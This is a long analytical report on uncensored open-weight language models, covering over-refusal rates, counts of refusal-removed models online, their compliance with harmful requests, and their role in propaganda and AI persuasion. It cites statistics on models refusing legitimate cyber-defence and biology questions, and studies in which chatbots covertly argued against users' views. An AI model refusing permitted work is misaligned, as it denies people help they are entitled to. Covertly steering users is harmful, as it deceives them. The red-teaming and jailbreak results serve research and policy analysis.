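Catching harmful content after it is generated works less well when the volume rises or there is no checkpoint. Kapoor and colleagues cite a concern that AI-generated child abuse images could overwhelm the police. A threatening message to a former partner may go through no filter, particularly if the sender uses an encrypted app.

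The safeguards in defenders' own tools can also slow them down. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three commercial and open models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software. They also refused more often when students explained that they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%), perhaps because people attempting jailbreaks make the same claim. These figures count vague or watered-down answers as refusals, and the models date from 2024.

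An attacker with an uncensored model has no such delays. Campbell and colleagues treat this as a reason to train models that judge intent better. It also supports giving defenders their own uncensored models, which would remove part of the attackers' advantage without reducing what attackers can do.

### The case for having them

Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, defends them in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He thinks it is clearly good for a popular public chatbot to resist explaining how to build a bomb, but he argues that people should be able to have a different kind of model on their own computers.

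One of his reasons is that many models refuse to help write fiction that contains torture or murder. He also objects to refusals of erotic role-play, which is legal, and of questions asked out of curiosity, since wondering how a bomb works is very different from building one. A critic can answer that these are reasons to draw the line more carefully. The MLCommons rules, for example, already allow a story in which a character encourages a bank robbery. But a request for a scene in which a character builds a bomb could come from a novelist or a bomber, and a model can't distinguish them, so any rule that blocks such requests from bombers will sometimes block novelists too.

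Hartford also appeals to ownership: "My toaster toasts when I want." He holds users responsible for what they do with a model, as they are for what they do with a knife or a car. I find this convincing for uses that affect only the user.

The case for uncensored models is weaker when their use harms people who never agreed to it, and when the person responsible is hard to find because the model ran on a home computer and no company kept a record.

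Hartford's cultural argument is that the open models of the time, which were trained on answers from ChatGPT, picked up American popular culture and a liberal political slant along with the refusals. He wants every group to have its own model, including Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. Kapoor and colleagues make a milder version of the point, that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, while open weights let others decide differently. But a model built for a religious community would presumably have its own refusals, so this is more an argument for replacing refusals than for removing them. Hartford replies that people need a model without refusals before they can add the ones they want. That is reasonable as engineering, but strangers can download the model without refusals too.

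Some researchers need models that will produce harmful text. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated how people behave online, including their toxic speech. It used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech. Similarly, people who build hate speech filters need examples of hate speech, and security testers need working attacks.

Defenders of uncensored models often also cite privacy and the distribution of power. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. These are benefits of open weights, and a model that still refuses harmful requests offers them too. They support uncensored models only indirectly, because anyone who has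 the weights can remove the refusals. To prevent uncensored models, a government would therefore have to stop open releases and lose these benefits as well, whereas a website can delete one uncensored model without losing them.

Hartford later asked GPT-4 to argue against him and published the result as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He grants there that both sides have some validity, but calls his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct".

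### Needless refusals

How much people gain from an uncensored model depends partly on how often ordinary models refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Over-refusal is uncommon in everyday use. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and some of those refusals may have been justified. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on medical questions and found that the highest refusal rate was 0.44%.

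Models refuse harmless questions much more often when the subject is sensitive. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those that touched on illegal activities.

Biology has some of the worst results. Besides their dangerous requests, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 ordinary research questions about human proteins. The average refusal rate across 18 of the 19 models was 20.0%, but rates varied widely. Thirteen of the 19 refused 6% or less, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5%. Weidener and colleagues work for a company that uses AI in science, so they have a stake in the subject, but they published their questions for others to check.

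A single model can look permissive or strict depending on the topic. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on subjects covered by its usage policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an independent tester got refusals to nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it asked the same model. Those refusals came from filters around the model, not from its weights.

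It is less clear whether safety requires needless refusals. *SSP-Bench* found a strong correlation: models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation. Results for individual models suggest that safety can at least come with fewer needless refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless biology questions as the version before it, yet both versions refused every question about the most dangerous organisms and toxins. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused 81.7% of those dangerous questions and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

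The benefits of uncensored models also have to be measured against a baseline. A biologist whose chatbot refuses to discuss an ordinary protein can switch to one of the thirteen models that rarely do, most of which still refuse at least some dangerous requests. A novelist with a violent plot may have fewer alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh such benefits against the harm. The formula can't supply one either, because the person who benefits, such as the novelist, is not the person harmed, such as the recipient of a phishing email.

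## How many uncensored models exist and what they agree to do

The harm that uncensored models add depends partly on how easy they are to get and how readily they comply with harmful requests. Researchers have tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face and have tested small samples of them with such requests. The totals range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as a separate model.

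### Finding the models

Hugging Face held over two million models by September 2025, too many to test one at a time. Every count of uncensored models therefore depends on what people write about the models they upload.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used the simplest search, looking for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" in the names, tags and descriptions of models and excluding any that don't generate text. By 9 September 2025, he had found 8,608 repositories (pages where people publish a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. The repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, though figures were missing for nearly a tenth of them. By comparison, one ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38 million.

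Lin and colleagues identified uncensored models partly by tracing what they were built from. Many models have thin descriptions, but their pages often name the model they were derived from or the data they were trained on. A model fine-tuned on a collection of toxic text is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't say so. The researchers linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets in a network, labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and trained a program to predict the status of the others from their descriptions and their neighbours in the network. The program classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. By July 2025 it had found 11,598 uncensored models. The labels came largely from publishers' own descriptions, so the 98.9% mostly measures agreement with those, but the team also ran 84 of the models and judged all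 of them uncensored.

The most recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers models published from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
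|---|---|---|---|
| Search ended | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Method | Links to known models and datasets | Keywords | Keywords and known accounts, sorted by GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories | 12,360 repositories |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | Not separated from originals | 8,164 |
| Everything else | About 2,950 models, including base models | Not separated from copies | 3,471 originals, 547 merged models, 178 datasets |

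### Why the totals disagree

Copies explain most of the gap. People compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so it can run on an ordinary computer, and then upload the result as a new repository. Without these copies, Lin and colleagues' total is about 2,950 models and 10a Labs' is about 4,000, including models made by merging existing ones. Those two figures are much closer than 11,598 and 3,471. The 10a Labs figure covers eight more months but leaves out everything published before 2024.

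The base models that Lin and colleagues include add little to the number of models but a great deal to the number of downloads.

A keyword search produces both false hits and misses. It can include a romance-writing model that is tagged "roleplay" but still has all its refusals, and miss an altered model with an ordinary name and no description. If Sokhansanj's list contained as many false hits as 10a Labs' did, only about 6,000 of the 8,608 repositories would be left, but this is a rough guess because the two searches used different words and filters. The network method removes some of these mistakes, but it can't find models outside the network, and most of its 17,104 candidates also came from searching for words like "uncensored".

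The accuracy of the 10a Labs figures is unknown because GPT-5 sorted the results in a single pass and the researchers did not compare its decisions with human ones. They acknowledge this limitation, which affects their figures for both models and applications.

Each count covers a single site and excludes private collections. Lin and colleagues searched five other sites for the models in their study and found a third of them on at least one. The totals therefore probably overstate how many different models exist and understate how many places offer them.

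### The rise in output after automation

Altering a model used to take some technical knowledge. In November 2025 a free program appeared that automates most of the work. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055, and people who used the program were more likely than others to make a second model.

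The program probably explains only part of the increase. It accounted for a little over half of the new originals, and people made the other 150 or so a month in other ways, or without saying how. That is still well above the earlier average of 89 a month. But output was already growing during the 22 months that average covers, so it understates how many models people were making by the end of that period. Lin and colleagues, who include copies, saw new uploads rise from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj noticed a slowdown in mid-2025 and attributed it to a shortage of notable new models to modify.

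Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed close to half since then. 10a Labs attributes the increase to availability, since Alibaba's Qwen models are widely used and free to download.

These increases can overstate the added risk, because the fiftieth uncensored version of the same model gives a fraudster almost nothing that the first one didn't. How quickly a new and more capable model gets its first uncensored version would matter more, but none of these studies measured that.

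### Why copies outlast the original

One person usually alters a model and another makes it easy to run. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that publish original uncensored models and 1,011 that publish compressed copies, and only 24% of the first group do both. The people who make the copies take files from public pages, convert them for home computers and publish the results under their own names, and some take requests.

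Each original has 2.4 copies on average. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay up, because each has its own page and usually a different owner. Compression also does little to restore refusals. In a small test by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they came from. Other people published 73 copies of one uncensored model that a company had paid a well-known developer to make for its service.

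The number of copies per original varies a lot. A single account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that account the average falls to about 1.9. Some originals may have no copies. 10a Labs also inferred from the number of copies that models survive deletion, and did not track any models after they were removed.

An account that had published 936 copies, or 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says those models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Even so, removing that account took down far more models than deleting a single original would have. Three accounts, including that one, had published 52% of all the copies, so a host could disrupt this part of the supply most easily, if its rules allowed it and it wanted to.

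### Downloads are not users

Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's figure. The number of people who downloaded the models is far smaller.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, describes some of the problems with download counts. It used internal records, which are more precise than the public figures because they count at most one download per user, per model, per day. Even in these records, old models have an inflated share because outdated software keeps fetching them automatically when nobody is really using them. The main analysis therefore excludes downloads of models more than a year old, and it treats the remaining downloads as a sign of attention rather than a measure of use.

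Inflated download counts are a serious problem for the 179 million figure. Ten models account for nearly half of that total. Four are base models from before 2023, the kind whose counts automated software inflates, and two others are ordinary assistants that Mistral published itself. Sokhansanj's figure of 43 million avoids most of this problem, but it still counts a person again each time they set up the same model on a new rented computer.

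Download counts can also understate use. A website operator may download a model once and then offer it to thousands of customers, none of whom appear in the count. One erotic role-play site that Lin and colleagues studied had over 14,000 active users and ran on two uncensored models, which it had renamed so that customers wouldn't recognise them.

### What people build with them

Applications are a better guide to what people want from uncensored models, and much of the demand is for sex and fiction. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on models they classed as uncensored. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic stories. Some offered more than one. On 29 of the role-play sites, they found characters that users could exploit for child sexual abuse content. Model descriptions show a similar pattern, with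 developers advertising erotic role-play for 3,446 of the 11,598 models and offensive cybersecurity for 413.

The list of websites is incomplete, which could matter because the underlying models are presumably harder to identify on sites whose operators have something to hide. The researchers began with 188 candidate sites and could identify the models for only 65.

The researchers collected 16,106 listings from three criminal forums known for advertising malicious AI services, and only 32 involved uncensored models that they could name. About 20 of these promoted an application, and the others explained how to set one up at home as a cheaper alternative to paid criminal services. The count would not include sellers who don't disclose which model their service runs on, or criminals who download a model without telling anyone.

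The two studies of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found very different shares of malicious applications. Lin and colleagues, who had two security professionals review their search results, found 229 applications that used uncensored models, most of them for harmless purposes, and classified 14 (6%) as malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious.

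Some of that difference may be real, since the second search ended eight months later. But 10a Labs used a broad definition, which covers hacking, fraud, malware and any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It classed the other 75% of applications as ambiguous and none as harmless, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents. Here too, an AI model made the judgements. The findings show that people openly publish tools for hacking and fraud that run on uncensored models, but 25% is a weak estimate of how common these tools are.

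Most of these projects are also small. GitHub users give stars to bookmark projects they like, and these projects had about 11,600 in total, an average of seven each. Nine were dedicated malware generators, and another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which can serve defenders as well as attackers.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth sped up months before the automatic program appeared, so the surge in new models can't have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to the spread of software that downloads and runs a compressed model with one command. That software appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Convenience seems to matter more to developers than having thousands of models to choose from.

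### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand, avoiding well-known safety tests in case the uncensored models had been trained on them. The 20 modified models came from the main model families, and Sokhansanj favored large, recent ones that could still run on expensive home hardware. GPT-5 then classified each answer as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal. Sokhansanj also graded 300 of the answers, and GPT-5 reached the same verdict on compliance in 99.7% of them.

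The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. An earlier preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 74.1% and 18.8%, based on an AI grader that later did worse in the comparison with human judgements. 10a Labs repeats the older figure.

Model size made no consistent difference to compliance. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth most compliant, ahead of several much larger ones. The most compliant model answered nearly every request in full.

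This comparison of averages is weak because most of the 20 modified models were not made from the five unmodified ones, so some of the gap could come from differences between model families. Lin and colleagues compared uncensored models more directly with the models they came from, using 55 harmful requests. The share of answers without a refusal rose from 21% to 78% where developers had used further training, and from 13% to 68% where they had edited the weights directly. Each group had only twelve uncensored models, but increases this large leave little doubt that the changes to the models caused them.

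### Which requests they answer

In Sokhansanj's tests, the biggest change was for harmful instructions, the category that includes fraud. Unmodified models complied with practically none of these requests, while modified models complied with more than 75%. But the category had only three requests, which were for instructions for making an illegal drug, an email pressing someone to harm themselves, and a phishing script aimed at elderly people. The rate for unmodified models is therefore based on only 15 answers from five models.

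Unmodified models refused less often in other categories. They already complied with 30% of the requests for misinformation in the European part of the test, though this figure is again based on just a few answers. They were also fairly willing to help with requests that break Chinese rules on social stability. Chinese rules are the basis for 23 of the requests, including one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Writing that poem counts as much towards the 80% as writing a phishing script.

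Requests for biased content, such as an argument that women are unsuited to leadership, showed the smallest increase. Sokhansanj suggests that people who make uncensored models don't prioritize bias. This category has about ten requests, so the small increase could also be an accident of how they were worded.

Lin and colleagues' results also seem, at first sight, to show that uncensored models hold back on hateful material. The table gives some of their categories. GPT-4o assigned the harm scores, rating each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

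| Type of request | Uncensored: answers without a refusal | Safety-trained: answers without a refusal | Uncensored: average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% | 4.64 |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% | 4.61 |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% | 4.47 |
| Physical harm | 68% | 22% | 3.77 |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% | 4.47 |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% | 3.79 |

In the row for hate, the refusal rate and the average harm score are inconsistent. If 47% of those answers had been real refusals, each scoring 1 or at most 2, the average could not have been higher than 3.6, even if every other answer had scored 5, but it was 4.47. The row for adult content has the same problem. The likely cause is that refusals were counted by stock phrases, so an apology followed by the hateful text would count as a refusal. Judging by the harm scores, uncensored models were about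 as willing to write hateful text as to help with fraud.

### Whether the answers are any use

A high compliance rate doesn't mean the answers are correct. Sokhansanj counts a few vague sentences that give the user no real guidance as partial compliance, which is included in the 80.0% compliance rate. Full compliance requires a direct, detailed answer, but GPT-5 had no instruction to check whether a recipe would work or a program would run.

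The harm scores have the same gap. They measure how far an answer breaks OpenAI's usage policy, so confident instructions for something that could never work can receive a 5.

Sokhansanj argues that removing a model's refusals doesn't require sacrificing capability, since the modified models rarely broke down. Of their answers, 0.6% were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as the same sentence repeated over and over, while the unmodified models produced neither. This shows that the modified models still write fluently, but the Combating Terrorism Center notes that models can perform measurably worse after their refusals are removed.

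People also prefer to alter small models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home graphics card, and 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection had between 3 and 8 billion. In an experiment that Sokhansanj cites, researchers trying to make working ransomware got a basic version from an uncensored model, then turned to a more capable, safety-trained model to improve it.

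## Misinformation and political influence

Almost any recent language model can write a false news story, because the story only has to read well. The risk added by uncensored models depends on whether ordinary models refuse to write such stories, and on whether more false stories change what people believe.

### Two routes to a false belief

An operator, such as an intelligence service or a hired propagandist, can use a language model to write misleading material for others to read. A chatbot can also give false information directly to users, who may only have wanted to check a fact.

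Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) describes conservative influencers using an "alternative" chatbot to spread disinformation at a time when more people were turning to AI to verify what they read. Such a chatbot may give users false answers, and influencers can present those answers as confirmation from a neutral machine.

The lack of refusals explains little of this, since asking whether an election was stolen isn't a harmful request. Ordinary chatbots get such questions wrong too. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated a pro-Kremlin network's false claims 33% of the time.

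In May 2025 the commercial chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate the common fear that a company could quietly steer what millions of users believe. Refusals offer little protection against this because they are meant to stop misuse by users rather than by the company.

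A chatbot sold as uncensored might mislead people more than an ordinary one. Two possible reasons, both guesses, are that its makers may have trained it on slanted text and that its users may trust it because of the label.

### What an operator could gain

AI most clearly helps propagandists by increasing their output. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, they examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled while the articles stayed as persuasive as before. The study covers only one site and compares using AI with using none, so it doesn't show whether an uncensored model would help propagandists more than an ordinary chatbot.

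Language models save campaigns less money than the low price of machine-written text would suggest. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 presumably goes to getting people to read it.

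A model also lets operators write in languages they don't speak and invent characters to speak for them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically.

A model can tailor its message to each reader and respond to the reader's objections. In experiments, responding to objections increased persuasion far more than tailoring did.

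### A network with its own models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, is probably the clearest case of an influence operation that runs uncensored models. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network with support from a Moscow institute and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The company counted more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025. Most posed as local news outlets, and a few posed as fact-checkers and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages new to the network. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the network's earlier output at over 19,000 articles a month and notes CopyCop's close technical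 ties to DCWeekly, the site that Wack and colleagues studied.

Several clues suggest that CopyCop runs its own models. A television interview with Dougan showed a script that calls software for running models locally, and a server linked to him had a login page for a similar program. The US Treasury and the *Washington Post* had already reported that the GRU paid for his servers. The evidence that these models are uncensored is weaker. Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama at a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, and the *Post* had reported something similar. Recorded Future then picked out two models as likely candidates, partly because they were popular.

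The network seems to use its models mostly to rewrite articles from real news outlets. The rewritten articles fill its websites and make them look genuine. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried stories the network had made up or received any mention on social media, while the other 29 only republished rewritten news. Almost anyone can get an ordinary chatbot to rewrite a news story. The stories meant to do damage rely on forged documents, staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, and deepfake videos.

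Dougan complained that Western models were biased. He told the roundtable that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on. Removing a model's refusals would not remove this bias, because a model that complies with every request can still describe the invasion of Ukraine as an invasion, as its training text did. To change the slant, an operator needs the weights and the right training data, and could start with an open-weight model that still refuses harmful requests.

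Recorded Future thinks the local models probably limit the CopyCop network. One fabricated story about a Russian attack ended with a model-generated note that the rewrite had kept the key details, and elsewhere the network published model output asking for clarification. The analysts say that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. But both candidate models had only 8 billion weights and came from a family released in 2024, so their size and age may explain the mistakes as much as the removal of refusals does. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

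The analysts found that CopyCop's methods had barely changed. They still rate its impact as significant because sympathetic influencers spread its fabricated stories, some of which reach mainstream politics.

### Operators who used ordinary ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that relied on hosted ChatGPT accounts and did not need an uncensored model.

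The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to make some fake material, including supposedly leaked documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a front research centre in Latin America whose local employees wrote much of its published research themselves, apparently without knowing who employed them.

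The operation's greatest success owed little to AI. By their own account, the Russian operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for him. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had seen. The impersonation did not require a chatbot, and the operators' reports also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

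AI helped the Iranian operation more. Its operators invented seven writers, used ChatGPT to polish long articles under those names, and placed almost 100 of the articles in small outlets around the world. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the language sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years earlier.

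OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which accounts promoted a self-described expert institute based in Israel. ChatGPT wrote the posts that sent people to the institute's website but none of the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

All these cases came to light because OpenAI can see what its users ask for. Olejnik (2025) argues in *AI Propaganda Factories* that this makes hosted models poorly suited to covert work, and that the real concern is models people run themselves. No provider monitors a local model, so investigators have to wait for operators to make a mistake, as CopyCop did when it left chatbot text in its output. Operators therefore probably rely on hosted chatbots less than the known cases suggest.

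### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement shifted by an average of about 9 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

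A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1. Telling models to pack in facts worked better, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible.

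In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, write at least 12 candidates for each reply. A second model then chose the candidate it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards of commercial ones.

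The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's own service on 56,283 conversations with known changes in opinion. A propagandist would first need similar data and a model to train on it, though once someone had published such a model, others could download it.

The commercial models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points with their safety training intact, because they do not normally refuse to argue for a political position.

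Telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, although its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points. Still, about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, these conversations were about policies, which usually have some true arguments on either side. An operator who wants people to believe that a politician took a bribe that never happened has to rely on fabrication.

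In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they had paid preparation time and a chance to win £1,000, but commercial models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children when participants could donate part of a £1 bonus.

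The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard barely correlated with their sense that the other side had made things up.

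In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid participants to take part in a political conversation. Velez and colleagues instead tested political persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built an assistant with the usual features of a commercial product and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the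 end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a simple question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert effect corresponds to 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation corresponds to 21 points.

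The main reason was a lack of opportunity. Participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks the assistant had raised basic income with only a third of those assigned to the covert version. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

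If only the other 60% could have changed their minds, the effect on them was about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small. The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert arguments' effect weeks later, after it had had time to fade. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that covertly favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

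In the experiment, two ordinary models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, followed instructions to persuade users covertly. An operator who wants a chatbot that steers its users therefore doesn't need an uncensored model.

### Is supply the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that a shortage of false stories has never limited misinformation. Anyone who wants to believe that a politician is corrupt can already find an article to support that belief, and people have only so much time to read. On this view, doubling the supply would change little. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the strong results from studies have carried over to the real world.

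Evidence from real operations mostly supports this. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main problem, distribution. The 29 CopyCop sites that nobody had mentioned on social media illustrate that problem. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (NBC News, 2025) reports that all nine established influence operations studied by the analytics company Graphika had adopted AI, and that they often used it badly.

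The persuasion results can look more alarming than they are. If one voter in 200 had an open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and the effect were as large as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, support across the whole electorate would move by about 0.1 percentage points, and by less once the effect had faded. That could decide only an extremely close vote. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income as their topic partly because few people have firm opinions about it, so support for a well-known candidate would presumably be harder to reduce.

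But the Iranian case weakens the sceptics' argument. Better writing got the fake authors past editors, so AI improved distribution as well as supply. OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those built on fake social media accounts. The argument is also weaker for languages where propaganda has been scarce. A Swahili site may face less competition than another English one, although Recorded Future does not report how many people read CopyCop in Swahili.

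Political campaigns may also get voters' attention by starting the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. If enough people reply, results from studies that paid participants to talk with AI will become more relevant to elections.

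A small number of false stories can also do harm without changing an election. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster classified 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026 by their likely consequences. They judged 94 (84%) to be substantially false or misleading, but only 46 (41%) to have a real potential for specific harm.

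The possible harms fall into eight fields, including public disorder, abuse, financial loss, damage to health, and changes in political attitudes. Some of these harms require persuading only a few people. A false cancer cure can kill a single reader who believes it, and a false rumour about a crime can bring a small crowd to someone's house. Changing attitudes to climate policy takes many readers and probably years, and the sceptical argument is strongest for slow changes like this.

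Full Fact doesn't claim its sample is representative, so the 41% can't serve as a general rate. The sample consists of AI-generated videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements from chatbots, and uncensored language models would have played little part in most of those.

### What the missing refusal adds

The best test of how readily models produce misinformation is in *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The researchers attacked eight models with direct requests, encoded instructions, prompts in several languages and jailbreaks. The scores are the percentages of prompts that produced a rule-breaking answer.

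| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
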